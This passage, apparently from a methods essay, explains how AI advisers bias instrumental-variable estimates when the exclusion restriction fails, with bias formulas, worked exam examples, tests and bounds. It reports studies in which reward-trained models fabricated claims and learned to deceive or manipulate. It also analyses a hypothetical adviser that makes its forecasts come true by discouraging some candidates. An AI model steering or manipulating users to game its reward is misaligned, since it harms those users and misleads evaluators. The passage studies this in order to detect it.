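In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the model began to say goodbye more, sometimes for no reason. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on a real-world reward changed s in ways that had little to do with the quality of the advice. However, the reward was based on hearts rather than on decisions or outcomes such as exam scores.

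Developers can also select messages without retraining the model that writes them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

More recent training experiments have produced larger changes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. False claims also increased. In one test with stubborn listeners, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

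Forecasts can become more accurate without any training. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. The first contained $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. In one study, 201 people played five rounds. The "AI" made the same arbitrary prediction every time, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices.

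Naito and Shirado see this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but there may be a more mundane explanation. The increase came from the group for whom the prediction was always "both". Their second box was therefore always empty, and anyone who took only that box earned nothing that round. Either way, an observer who counted only matches would conclude that the AI was getting better at prediction.

None of these experiments measured an outcome while holding the decision fixed, so none directly shows that training increases the kind of effect that violates the exclusion restriction when following the advice is the treatment. The case for this rests on two findings. Han and colleagues found with real users that training on a reward changes s, and Luettgau and colleagues found that s can affect well-being before anyone has acted on the advice. It would be surprising if training on well-being scores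 didn't strengthen this effect. The inference is much weaker for exam results months later.

### How strong the pressure is in practice

Many forecasting systems train on past events, which their answers can't change, so they can improve their scores only by knowing more. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses how to train such systems, and lists self-fulfilling forecasts as a problem that still needs investigation. Hudson suggests that a system might still steer events, for example if it searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or if it keeps maximising its score after release, when it could influence events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that this doesn't require long-term planning, because a system that maximises the accuracy of one forecast at a time still benefits if that forecast makes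 itself come true.

Hudson also mentions selection between whole systems, which seems the most likely of these for advisers. A company that compares two versions of its adviser and keeps the one whose users do better selects for direct effects, even if it never trains on those users' results.

Noise limits this selection. To detect the 4-point improvement in the first table with 80% power, a developer would need about 2,000 students for each version and would have to wait for the exam. A single university could hardly train an adviser this way, but a company with millions of users could. Longer conversations are also harder to optimise. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with training on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to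 make manipulation more effective.

Short conversations leave less room for s. Most of the hospital chatbot's conversations were a single question and answer, and one reply can teach someone only a little econometrics. But the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to deceive and manipulate in one or two steps. Brevity probably protects better when the outcome takes sustained effort than when it is a rating or a mood.

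Sometimes users barely control the outcome. A conversation can persuade a small investor to buy a share but can't change the share's return, so an adviser rewarded on that return has little to gain except from better forecasts. This is about the best case for the exclusion restriction, provided that D also records how much the investor bought and when they sold. The restriction is less plausible if the adviser has a large following, because its forecasts can then move the price. *Performative Power* (2022) argues more generally that a firm's ability to steer people, as opposed to learning about them, depends on how much power it has over them.

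Steering often helps the user. A human tutor whose pay depended on exam results would explain difficult topics and calm students' nerves, and an adviser trained on exam scores may learn to do the same. Its students would be better off, but the Wald ratio would become a worse estimate of the timetable's effect on them.

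## The size and direction of the bias

A direct effect of one point on every invited student can add far more than one point to the Wald ratio, because the ratio attributes the invitation's effect on everyone else to the compliers. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) points out, the standard calculation wrongly assigns any direct effect of the instrument to the treatment.

### The Wald ratio without the exclusion restriction

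Suppose independence, relevance and monotonicity hold but exclusion doesn't, so Y(d,1) and Y(d,0) can differ. An invitation then changes each group's average score as follows.

| Group | Share | Response to the invitation | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | $\pi_c$ | Start following | LATE + $\delta_c$ |
| Never-takers | $\pi_n$ | Don't follow either way | $\delta_n$ |
| Always-takers | $\pi_a$ | Follow either way | $\delta_a$ |

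Here $\delta_n$ is the average of Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) among never-takers, and $\delta_a$ is the average of Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) among always-takers. The compliers' total change is the sum of the two brackets from the first section. Among compliers, $\delta_c$ is the average effect of the invitation when they follow, and the LATE is the average effect of following without an invitation.

The ITT effect adds up the last column, weighted by the groups' shares:

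$$\text{ITT} = \pi_c(\text{LATE} + \delta_c) + \pi_n\delta_n + \pi_a\delta_a.$$

Without defiers, the invitation raises the following rate by $\pi_c$. Dividing by that gives

$$\text{Wald ratio} = \text{LATE} + \delta_c + \frac{\pi_n\delta_n + \pi_a\delta_a}{\pi_c}.$$

The compliers' direct effect is added to the bias without scaling. Each other group's direct effect is first multiplied by the number of people in that group per complier, because they contribute to the numerator of the estimate but not to its denominator.

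We can check the formula on the version of the study adviser example in which each conversation was worth 2.5 points and the timetable 5. The 400 followers are compliers, so the LATE is 5 and $\delta_c$ is 2.5. Of the 600 never-takers, 400 talked to the adviser and 200 never opened it, so $\delta_n$ is (400 × 2.5) / 600 = 1.67. The formula gives 5 + 2.5 + (0.6 × 1.67) / 0.4 = 10, which matches our earlier estimate for following. Half of the 5-point error comes from the followers' own conversations and half from the conversations of people who ignored the timetable.

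Putting the bias over a single denominator makes it easier to read:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\pi_c\delta_c + \pi_n\delta_n + \pi_a\delta_a}{\pi_c}.$$

The numerator is the average direct effect over everyone in the experiment, so the bias has the same sign as that average, whatever the true effect of following the advice. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger experiment narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

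Angrist and colleagues wrote the bias in a slightly different way, which Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023), in *Canonical Research Designs IV*, sets out. They group never-takers and always-takers together as noncompliers. The Wald ratio is then the compliers' total change plus

$$\text{average direct effect on noncompliers} \times \frac{\text{share of noncompliers}}{\text{share of compliers}}.$$

This version leaves the LATE and $\delta_c$ together in the compliers' total.

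Goldsmith-Pinkham also gives a simpler formula, in which the bias is the direct effect divided by the complier share, $\delta/\pi_c$. It applies when the invitation adds the same amount to the outcome with or without the treatment. Strictly, it also requires compliers to have the same average direct effect as everyone else. That assumption seems reasonable for a study tip in an email, which every student reads, but doubtful for a conversation, which some students never have.

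### People whose treatment stays the same

The invitation may have a direct effect on noncompliers, even though it doesn't change whether they take the treatment. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) argues that ordinary economic incentives often give them a reason to change something else in response.

His main example is the effect of college on earnings, with a randomly awarded tuition subsidy as the instrument. Always-takers would go to college anyway, so the subsidy just gives them more money. If having more money leads people to work less, the subsidy lowers the always-takers' later earnings without changing their education. In his second example, the instrument is a law that requires some pupils to stay in school until they turn 18. Never-takers drop out regardless, but those under the law must put effort into not getting caught, which leaves them less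 time for paid work.

Both cases have counterparts in AI advice. If an invitation includes free access to an adviser that normally costs money, students who would have paid for it can spend the money on a textbook or work fewer shifts. A never-taker who gets daily reminders to try the adviser loses a little time and perhaps some goodwill.

Jones also works out a correction. He assumes that the subsidy doesn't affect never-takers, and his LATE includes the compliers' own direct effect, so the bias is $(\pi_a/\pi_c)\,\delta_a$. He bases $\delta_a$ on a finding that students who received grants instead of loans later earned $2,657 a year less, from a base of $51,025, which is about 5%. If subsidies raise college attendance by half, there are two always-takers for every complier, and the bias is 2 × −5 = −10 percentage points. Correcting for this bias raises an estimated return to college from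 22% to 32%.

The correction is large, but it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate, because it rests on a number from a different setting and even its sign is uncertain. Jones notes that students with less to pay might invest more in their skills or search for jobs more effectively. If the subsidy raised always-takers' earnings by 5%, the same arithmetic would cut the 22% to 12%.

To measure $\delta_a$ directly, Jones proposes a second lottery that gives people cash worth as much as the subsidy, whether or not they go to college. Comparing college-goers with and without the cash shows the effect of the money alone, as long as the cash doesn't change who attends. The same approach could measure the value of free access to an adviser, but it would miss the effect of anything the adviser told people.

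### Low take-up

The bias, $\delta/\pi_c$, shrinks as the complier share grows. The table shows the bias for examples from earlier sections, assuming the invitation directly adds 1 unit to everyone's outcome.

| Treatment | Complier share | Bias from a direct effect of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the study adviser | 80% | 1.25 |
| Following its timetable | 40% | 2.5 |
| Using the hospital chatbot | 17.1% | 5.8 |
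| Getting a flu vaccine after a letter to the physician | 11.9% | 8.4 |
| Using GPT-UAI after the second set of emails | 10.9% | 9.2 |

In the hospital trial, Chen and colleagues estimated that using the chatbot cut prescribing by 27 percentage points. Suppose the hospital's message alone cut prescribing by 1 point, perhaps by prompting patients to think about what they wanted from the visit. The chatbot's own effect would then be about 21 points. The message could account for the whole estimate only if it alone cut prescribing by 4.6 points, the full ITT effect, which is hard to believe.

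Low take-up makes the direct effect a larger share of the estimate by shrinking the genuine part of the ITT effect. Dividing by a small number doesn't change that share, because it magnifies the genuine and direct effects equally. In the hospital example, the direct effect is 1 / 4.6, or 22%, of both the ITT effect and the estimate. If following the advice adds 10 points, it contributes 4 points to the ITT effect when 40% of people are compliers, but only 1 point when 10% are. An email that helps everyone by 1 point contributes 1 point in both cases. The Wald ratio is therefore 12.5 with 40% compliers and 20 with 10%, and half of the second estimate is bias.

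Sawada (2019), in *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions*, gives a rule for the bias in experiments where the control group can't get the treatment. If the bias is measured against the combined effect of the offer and the treatment on people who take the treatment, it equals the direct effect of the offer on decliners multiplied by the number of decliners per taker. The bias is therefore smaller than the direct effect if more than half of people take the treatment, and larger if fewer than half do.

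His application is a microcredit experiment in Morocco, where a lottery decided which villages got access to small loans. Access could affect villagers who never borrowed, for example because it changed local wages or because they knew they could borrow later. Among people who already had a business, the usual instrumental-variable estimate is that borrowing raised log sales by 2.29, which, taken literally, is almost a tenfold increase in sales.

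Sawada instead used sales before the experiment to estimate what borrowers and non-borrowers would each have sold without access. He found an effect of 1.03 on borrowers and 0.28 on non-borrowers. The usual estimate is 2.2 times as large as his estimate for borrowers. A direct effect of 0.28 would explain the gap if there were about 4.5 non-borrowers for every borrower. However, neither the difference between the two estimates (p = 0.182) nor the 0.28 is statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with no direct effect.

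A simulation avoids this uncertainty because the researchers choose the true effects. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (Pashley, Keele and Miratrix, 2024) includes a simulation in which 85% of people were noncompliers and the instrument directly raised their outcomes by 0.20 standard deviations. The effect on compliers was 0.50 standard deviations. The bias was much larger than 0.20 because the estimate attributed the noncompliers' gains to the other 15%. The formula gives a bias of 0.85 × 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.13 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on compliers.

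Pashley and colleagues found that they could reduce this bias by sorting people into strata, using characteristics recorded before the experiment that predicted who would comply, and then dropping the strata with few compliers or giving them less weight. This helps because most of the bias comes from those strata. Sorting alone achieves little. If researchers weight each stratum's estimated effect by its number of compliers, they are usually dividing the same total gain by the same number of compliers as they would without strata.

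Suppose half of the students are keen and 70% of them follow the timetable, compared with 10% of the rest. If the invitation directly adds 1 point to everyone's score, the bias is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 points in the whole sample but only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 points among the keen students.

Dropping strata can also increase the bias, as Pashley and colleagues acknowledge, if the noncompliers with the largest direct effects are in the strata that researchers keep. Suppose only the keen students who reject the timetable have a direct effect, of 3 points. The bias is then 1.1 points in the whole sample and 1.3 among the keen students. This pattern of direct effects seems quite possible with an AI adviser, since a keen student who rejects the timetable may well have discussed it with the adviser at length. Dropping strata also changes whose effect researchers estimate.

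When take-up is low, a stronger invitation reduces the bias only if it raises take-up proportionally more than it raises the direct effect. Jones points out that a subsidy large enough to bring many more people into college also gives more money to always-takers. Invitations have the same problem. If a second round of emails raises the complier share from 20% to 30% but also raises the direct effect from 1 point to 2, the bias grows from 5 points to 6.7.

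### An adviser that makes its own forecasts come true

In the examples so far, direct effects have mostly had the same sign for everyone. An adviser that steers outcomes can help some people and harm others, which makes the direction of the bias less obvious.

Suppose a lottery invites half of the candidates for a licensing exam to use an AI adviser. Each candidate chooses study plan A or study plan B, and both plans give every candidate a 50% chance of passing. The uninvited candidates all choose B. The invited candidates all read the adviser's messages, which recommend A, and 40% of them switch to A. Following the advice means choosing A, so 40% of candidates are compliers, 60% are never-takers, and the true effect of following on passing is zero.

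The adviser tells everyone that candidates on plan A will pass and candidates on plan B will fail. At first it has no other influence, so half of each group passes and half of the adviser's forecasts are correct.

Now suppose the developer rewards the adviser when its forecasts match the results. For the reasons in the previous section, training may lead it to influence the results. After candidates have chosen, the adviser explains difficult topics to those on plan A, and their pass rate rises by 10 points to 60%. It keeps warning those on plan B that they are likely to fail, and their pass rate falls by 10 points to 40%.

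A comparison of followers with decliners now shows plan A ahead by 20 points. The Wald ratio points the other way. The invited candidates' overall pass rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%, compared with 50% for the uninvited, so the ITT effect is −2 points and the ratio is −2 / 0.4 = −5. In terms of the formula, the LATE is 0, $\delta_c$ is 10 and $\delta_n$ is −10:

$$0 + 10 + \frac{0.6 \times (-10)}{0.4} = -5.$$

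There are one and a half decliners for every follower, so the harm to decliners outweighs the help to followers.

The accuracy of the adviser's forecasts has risen from 50% to 60%, because "pass" is now right for 60% of the candidates on plan A and "fail" is right for 60% of those on plan B. The forecasts still contain no information about which candidates would pass on a given plan. Applying the adviser's rule to the uninvited candidates, who are all on plan B, would produce forecasts that are right half of the time, as before.

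Someone evaluating this adviser without a control group would see that its forecasts are accurate and that people who follow its advice do much better than those who decline it. They would probably conclude that the advice is good, even though the adviser has lowered the overall pass rate.

An adviser rewarded for passes has no incentive to discourage anyone. If it raises everyone's chance of passing by 10 points, the ITT effect is 10 and the Wald ratio is 10 / 0.4 = +25, so plan A appears to add 25 points when its true effect is zero. This time, comparing followers with decliners gives the correct answer, but only because the example has no selection, meaning that the candidates who switch are no abler than the others.

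The errors can also cancel. If the adviser raises followers' pass rate by 10 points and lowers decliners' by 6.7, the direct effects on the two groups offset each other and the Wald ratio is zero.

| Change for followers | Change for decliners | Follower–decliner gap | ITT effect | Wald ratio | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +10 | −10 | +20 | −2 | −5 | 60% |
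| +10 | −6.7 | +16.7 | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | +25 | 48% |

The true effect of plan A is zero in every row. In the third row, the Wald ratio is right even though the exclusion restriction fails for every candidate. The last row assumes that the adviser keeps forecasting "A passes, B fails", which becomes slightly less accurate once everyone is more likely to pass.

The estimated effect of using the adviser, by contrast, is correct in every row. It equals the ITT effect, because every invited candidate uses the adviser.

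The true effect of plan A depends on whether the candidate uses the adviser. It is zero for someone who has never talked to the adviser. But a candidate who already uses the adviser from the second row has a 60% chance of passing on plan A and a 40% chance on plan B, because the adviser treats the two choices differently. Following the advice therefore raises that candidate's chance of passing by 20 points. The formula can accommodate this by measuring the compliers' direct effect on plan B instead of plan A, which gives 20 − 10 − 15 = −5. So the Wald ratio of −5 is wrong both for someone who wants to know whether plan A itself helps and for someone who wants to know whether the adviser's users should follow its advice.

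### What determines the sign

Steering can bias the instrumental-variable estimate in either direction. The bias is positive if steering raises the invited group's average outcome and negative if it lowers it, and rewarding the adviser for forecasts that match outcomes doesn't determine which will happen. Suppose 40% of the invited candidates switch to plan A whatever the adviser forecasts. If the adviser forecasts that everyone will pass and raises everyone's chance of passing by 10 points, 60% of its forecasts are right and the Wald ratio is +25. If it instead forecasts that everyone will fail and lowers everyone's chance by 10 points, 60% of its forecasts are still right, but the ratio is −25.

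The sign can also change while the adviser's behaviour stays the same. In the next table, the adviser still adds 10 points for followers and takes 10 from decliners, but the number of invited candidates who follow varies.

| Invited candidates who follow | ITT effect | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6 | −30 |
| 40% | −2 | −5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2 | +3.3 |
| 80% | +6 | +7.5 |

As the share of people who follow approaches 100%, the ratio approaches +10, the direct effect on followers. But when few people follow, the ratio can be far below zero. Two universities could therefore test the same adviser and reach opposite conclusions about the same plan just because one sent a more persuasive invitation.

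The share of always-takers can also change the sign of the Wald ratio. Suppose 20% of candidates would choose plan A without an invitation, another 40% switch to it when invited, and the remaining 40% stay on plan B. The complier share is the same as in the original example, but the adviser now helps 60% of the invited candidates and harms 40%. The ITT effect is +2, and the Wald ratio is +5 instead of −5. For this adviser, the ratio is positive when more than half of the invited candidates end up on the plan that it predicts will succeed.

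The sign of the bias is easier to predict when the adviser is rewarded for a good outcome and researchers measure that same outcome. If training works, the average direct effect should be positive, and the Wald ratio should overestimate the recommendation's effect. This prediction doesn't extend to other outcomes. An adviser rewarded for exam passes might get candidates to study late into the night, which would bias the estimated effect on sleep downward.

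Random error also affects which of these biases researchers notice. With 1,000 candidates in each group, the standard error of the Wald ratio in this example is about 5.6 points. A ratio of −5 would look like no effect, which is the correct conclusion here, and researchers would need roughly 10,000 candidates per group to reliably distinguish it from zero. A ratio of +25 would be more than four standard errors from zero. At ordinary sample sizes, the adviser that helps everyone is therefore the most likely to lead researchers to conclude, confidently but wrongly, that its recommended plan works.

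## Tests and bounds for a failed exclusion restriction

Researchers can't observe the direct effect, δ, for any one person, but they can estimate its average in a group whose treatment the invitation can't change. Such a group has no compliers, so its ITT effect is the average direct effect and should be zero if exclusion holds. Hans van Kippersluis and Cornelius Rietveld set out a test of this kind in *Beyond Plausibly Exogenous* (2018). Economists call it a zero-first-stage test because the instrument's effect on the treatment, known as the first stage, is zero in this group.

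Suppose the university's lottery also includes students on a course that the adviser doesn't cover. They have no timetable to follow, so if invited students on this course do better in their exams than uninvited ones, the email must have helped them in some other way. Researchers can identify this group among both invited and uninvited students because the lottery doesn't affect which course a student takes. Because these students never talk to the adviser about their course, the test can detect the effect of a study tip in the email but not the effect of a conversation, which is often the bigger worry.

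### An AI assistant for customer service agents

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this test to an experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The agents had less than a year's experience and handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems by text chat. A lottery gave 2,895 of them access to an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of a chat, the assistant showed the agent a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent could send this text with one click, edit it first or ignore it, and customers saw only what the agent sent.

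The treatment was the share of a day's chats in which the agent sent a suggestion, with or without edits. This measures following (D) rather than use (U), because an agent can read a suggestion and then write something else. On an average day, agents with access sent suggestions in 29% of their chats.

| Outcome | ITT effect, all agents | Instrumental-variable estimate | ITT effect, agents who never sent a suggestion |
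|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem (logarithm) | −0.082 (0.012) | −0.323 (0.046) | +0.010 (0.019) |
| Length of chat (logarithm) | −0.011 (0.005) | −0.042 (0.020) | −0.008 (0.008) |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 (0.005) | −0.054 (0.021) | −0.011 (0.008) |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 (0.018) | +0.184 (0.079) | +0.039 (0.030) |
| Share of customers who came back within three days | 0.000 (0.002) | 0.000 (0.009) | 0.000 (0.003) |

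The figures in brackets are standard errors. The instrumental-variable estimates describe an agent who goes from never sending suggestions to sending one in every chat. That agent would take about 28% less time to identify problems, a change of −0.323 in log time, and earn ratings 0.18 higher. Customers came back with the same problem just as often, perhaps because Alibaba's rules still limited which solutions an agent could offer.

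The last column tests the exclusion restriction using the 17.9% of agents with access who never sent a suggestion. None of the effects on them is statistically significant, and Ni and colleagues take this as support for the restriction.

Among agents who never sent a suggestion, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on identification time runs from about −0.03 to +0.05, which excludes the effect of −0.082 among all agents. The test is nearly uninformative for ratings. These agents' ratings rose by 0.039, almost as much as the average for everyone with access, and the interval runs from −0.02 to +0.10. The data are therefore consistent with a direct effect of zero and with one twice as large as the whole ITT effect. If every agent had a direct effect of 0.039, the estimated effect of sending suggestions on ratings would fall from 0.184 to about 0.01.

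Chance seems the likelier explanation for the 0.039, though this judgement unavoidably involves some guesswork. If these agents had been quietly reading the suggestions, they should have started identifying problems faster, but they did not.

Another weakness is that the test appears to compare the agents who never sent a suggestion with the whole control group, since control agents account for about 1.3 million of its 1.48 million chats. Researchers can't identify which control agents would also have sent no suggestions, because those agents had no assistant. The analysis removes fixed differences between agents by measuring changes since before the experiment, but it still assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way. That is doubtful for new staff who are still learning. More experienced agents used the assistant less, so the agents who never sent a suggestion may have had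 less left to learn, which would hide part of any positive direct effect.

### What the agents who never used it can't show

Agents who never send a suggestion probably also pay the least attention to the assistant. Those who send some suggestions are a bigger concern, because on an average day agents ignored the suggestion in about 70% of chats, and an ignored suggestion can still be useful. Agents seem to have read many of the suggestions they rejected, since those with the highest earlier ratings took an average of 6.4 seconds to accept or reject one, and those with the lowest took 7.7. In a survey five months later, about three-quarters of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked agents agreed that the suggestions helped them understand customers' cases. An agent gets that benefit from reading the diagnosis, whether or not they send it.

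The assistant made suggestions mainly in the opening stage of a chat, but Ni and colleagues estimate that sending them in every chat would also cut agents' response time in the closing stage by about 8%. Customers sent shorter messages and fewer pictures. A smoother ending is part of the treatment's effect if the treatment is getting the assistant's help with a chat. But if the treatment is sending the suggested text, exclusion may fail, because an agent who has understood the problem better will finish the chat faster whatever they sent at the start. Data on agents who never sent a suggestion can't show whether it does, and neither can the closing-stage estimates, which assume exclusion.

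Ni and colleagues also split the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. Access raised ratings by 0.81 in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. They suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines, since these agents spent more time away in other chats when they used it. Regression to the mean could also explain much of this pattern. Agents with unusually good ratings one month tend to get worse ones the next, with or without an assistant. Among agents with access, average ratings rose by 0.80 in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.16 in the highest, and the estimated effects are close to these changes. Control agents should show the same tendency, but the published model doesn't list a separate change over time for each fifth, so it may not remove regression to the mean from the estimates.

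Ni and colleagues multiply each fifth's instrumental-variable estimate by its rate of use and get roughly the ITT effect. This doesn't test the exclusion restriction, because the estimate is the ITT effect divided by nearly the same rate. The product would be close to the ITT effect however badly exclusion failed.

### Instrumental inequalities

Other tests need no special group. In the licensing-exam example, among the invited candidates, the adviser raised the pass rate from 50% to 60% for the 40% who switched to plan A and lowered it to 40% for the rest. Exclusion therefore fails for every candidate, so we can use the example to check whether the data would reveal the failure.

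An invitation can move candidates off plan B but not onto it. If exclusion holds, the candidates who stay on plan B when invited would have been on plan B anyway, with the same results. So the share of candidates who are on plan B and fail can't be higher among the invited than among the uninvited, and the same goes for the share who are on plan B and pass. For plan A, the inequalities run the other way. In general, for every outcome y,

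$$P(Y=y, D=0 \mid Z=1) \le P(Y=y, D=0 \mid Z=0),$$

$$P(Y=y, D=1 \mid Z=1) \ge P(Y=y, D=1 \mid Z=0).$$

These are instrumental inequalities, and they follow from independence, monotonicity and exclusion together.

| Plan and result | Uninvited | Invited | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, pass | 50% | 24% | Must not rise |
| Plan B, fail | 50% | 36% | Must not rise |
| Plan A, pass | 0% | 24% | Must not fall |
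| Plan A, fail | 0% | 16% | Must not fall |

The data meet all four requirements because an adviser with no direct influence on results could have produced the same numbers. Suppose the candidates who stay on plan B are weaker and always have a 40% chance of passing. The others must then have a 65% chance on plan B, since 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 65 = 50, and a 60% chance on plan A. Plan A would therefore lower their chance of passing by 5 percentage points, as the Wald ratio implies.

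These inequalities detect a violation only if it is very large. With 60% of the invited candidates on plan B, the share who are on plan B and fail exceeds 50% only if the pass rate among plan B candidates drops below 16.7%, which would take a direct effect of more than 33 points. The required effect falls to 12.5 points if 20% of the invited candidates follow and to 2.6 points if 5% do, so low take-up makes a direct effect on decliners easier to detect, although it also magnifies the bias. A direct effect on followers is undetectable at any size in this example, because no uninvited candidate is on plan A.

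Kaido and Ponomarev (2026), in *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models*, give a general method for finding such inequalities. They draw a graph with a point for every possible observation, such as "invited, on plan B, failed", and link two points if the assumptions allow a single person to produce both. If no two points in a set are linked, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For example, nobody can fail on plan B if invited and pass on plan B if uninvited, because exclusion fixes each candidate's result on plan B. The two probabilities are 36% and 50%, which add up to 86%, so the data satisfy this inequality.

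Kaido and Ponomarev prove that for an instrument with two values, these inequalities capture everything the assumptions imply about the data. No other test of the same data could therefore detect the exclusion failure in the licensing-exam example. But in their simulations, accounting for people's characteristics and using instruments with many values substantially improved the chance of detecting violations, though some remained inherently hard to detect. A researcher could, for instance, check the inequalities separately among candidates with poor mock results, few of whom might switch plans.

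### Intervals that allow for a direct effect

Since passing a test doesn't establish exclusion, researchers can instead ask how much a given violation would matter. Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a simple way to do this in *Plausibly Exogenous* (2012). The researcher chooses a range of values for the direct effect, calculates the confidence interval for each value, and reports an interval that covers them all. If the direct effect is the same for everyone, each calculation uses

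$$\text{LATE} = \frac{\text{ITT} - \delta}{\pi_c}.$$

In the hospital trial, the offer of a chatbot cut prescribing by 4.6 percentage points, and 17.1% of the patients who received the offer used it. If the exclusion restriction holds, the 95% interval for the effect of using the chatbot runs from −34 to −19 points. If the hospital's message could itself have changed prescribing by up to 1 point in either direction, the interval runs from −40 to −14.

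Researchers can use a zero-first-stage group to help choose the range, as van Kippersluis and Rietveld do. In the Alibaba experiment, subtracting the estimated direct effect on identification time gives (−0.082 − 0.010) / 0.254 = −0.36, with an interval from about −0.54 to −0.19, so the assistant still clearly speeds up identification. The same calculation for ratings gives 0.01, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.31, so the finding on ratings doesn't survive the correction. Both intervals treat the two ITT estimates as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty.

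Researchers can also calculate the breakdown value, which is the smallest direct effect that would reduce the estimate to zero. If the direct effect is the same for everyone, the formula gives a breakdown value equal to the ITT effect. The next table gives breakdown values for the hospital trial, in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Direct effect that would erase the estimate | Direct effect that would erase its statistical significance |
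|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +1.1 |

The message alone is unlikely to have cut prescribing by 3 or 4 points. But if it led just three patients in a thousand to avoid an antibiotic, the antibiotic estimate would no longer be statistically significant.

This reassurance about prescriptions applies only to the effect of using the chatbot. If the treatment is following a particular piece of its advice, any effect of the rest of the conversation counts towards the direct effect. If the rest of the conversation cut prescribing by 27 points among users, the average direct effect would be 0.171 × 27 = 4.6 points, which is the breakdown value. Nothing in the trial rules this out.

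### How many people would have to be affected

Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, limits the share of people whose outcomes the instrument affects directly, rather than the average size of that direct effect. For yes/no treatments and outcomes, he derives the widest range of effects on compliers consistent with the data and a given share.

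His example is an American voting experiment. Randomly chosen voters received a message saying that researchers would monitor whether they voted in a 2006 primary and tell their neighbours. Researchers later used the message as an instrument to estimate how voting in one election affects the chance of voting in the next. They estimated an increase of 12.4 percentage points, with one-sided 95% limits of 9.1 and 15.9, from 229,435 observations. But some people may have voted in the later election because they remembered the message, whether or not they had voted in the primary.

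Duarte finds that the sign of the effect becomes uncertain once about 1% of people may be directly affected by the encouragement. In his formula, this threshold equals the ITT effect. The direct effect on one person's yes/no outcome can't exceed 1, so an ITT effect of 1 percentage point requires at least 1% of people to have changed their vote. Dividing by the small complier share turns this into an estimate of 12.4 points, but all of it could come from 1% of voters changing their vote because they remembered the message.

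In the licensing-exam example, the sign of the effect becomes uncertain once the encouragement can directly affect 2% of candidates. If it can directly affect up to 10%, the estimate of −5 points becomes a range from −30 to +20.

### Bounds without exclusion

*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) bounds the average effect on everyone instead of the effect on compliers. Its method doesn't require monotonicity and lets the treatment's effect differ from person to person. Older methods in the style of Conley and colleagues assume a linear equation for the outcome.

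The bounds allow for every possible value of the outcomes researchers can't observe. Of the invited candidates, 24% are on plan A and pass, and 60% aren't on plan A. If every invited candidate had chosen plan A, the pass rate would have been between 24% and 84%, because that 60% could all have failed or all have passed. If every uninvited candidate had chosen plan A, the pass rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. On plan B, the invited candidates' pass rate would have been between 24% and 64%, and the uninvited candidates' pass rate is known to be 50%.

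Exclusion requires invited and uninvited candidates to have the same pass rate on each plan, so the ranges for the two groups must overlap. Researchers can relax this requirement by allowing the two rates to differ by up to K. If half of the candidates are invited, the average effect of plan A lies in the following ranges.

| Largest allowed difference, K | Average effect of plan A on everyone, in points |
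|---|---|
| 0 (exclusion holds) | −26 to +34 |
| 10 points | −36 to +44 |
| No limit | −45 to +55 |

Every range includes zero, even the one that assumes exclusion holds, because most candidates never try plan A. With no limit on the size of the violation, the range for a yes/no outcome is always 100 points wide and cannot establish the sign of the effect. Researchers therefore need an argument for how large the violation could be, and the bounds only show what follows from that argument.

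Sometimes the data set a minimum for K. Suppose only 10% of the invited candidates on plan B passed. The invited candidates' range for plan B would then be 6% to 46%, which doesn't include the uninvited candidates' 50%. Exclusion must have failed, and K must be at least 4 points for the ranges to meet. Diegert and colleagues call this minimum the falsification point. It is more useful than a bare rejection because researchers can start their sensitivity analysis from it.

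### Which group has the direct effect

The methods so far treat all direct effects alike, but a researcher may trust exclusion for one compliance group and doubt it for another. In *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) relaxed the assumption one group at a time in the trial of flu-vaccine reminders. They analysed 2,893 patients from 1980, a severe flu year. When physicians received the reminder, 30.7% of their patients got the vaccine and 7.8% later went to hospital with respiratory problems. Without the reminder, the figures were 19.0% and 9.2%.

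| Groups that may have a direct effect | Effect on compliers | Effect on always-takers | Effect on never-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8.2 (6.8) | 0 | 0 |
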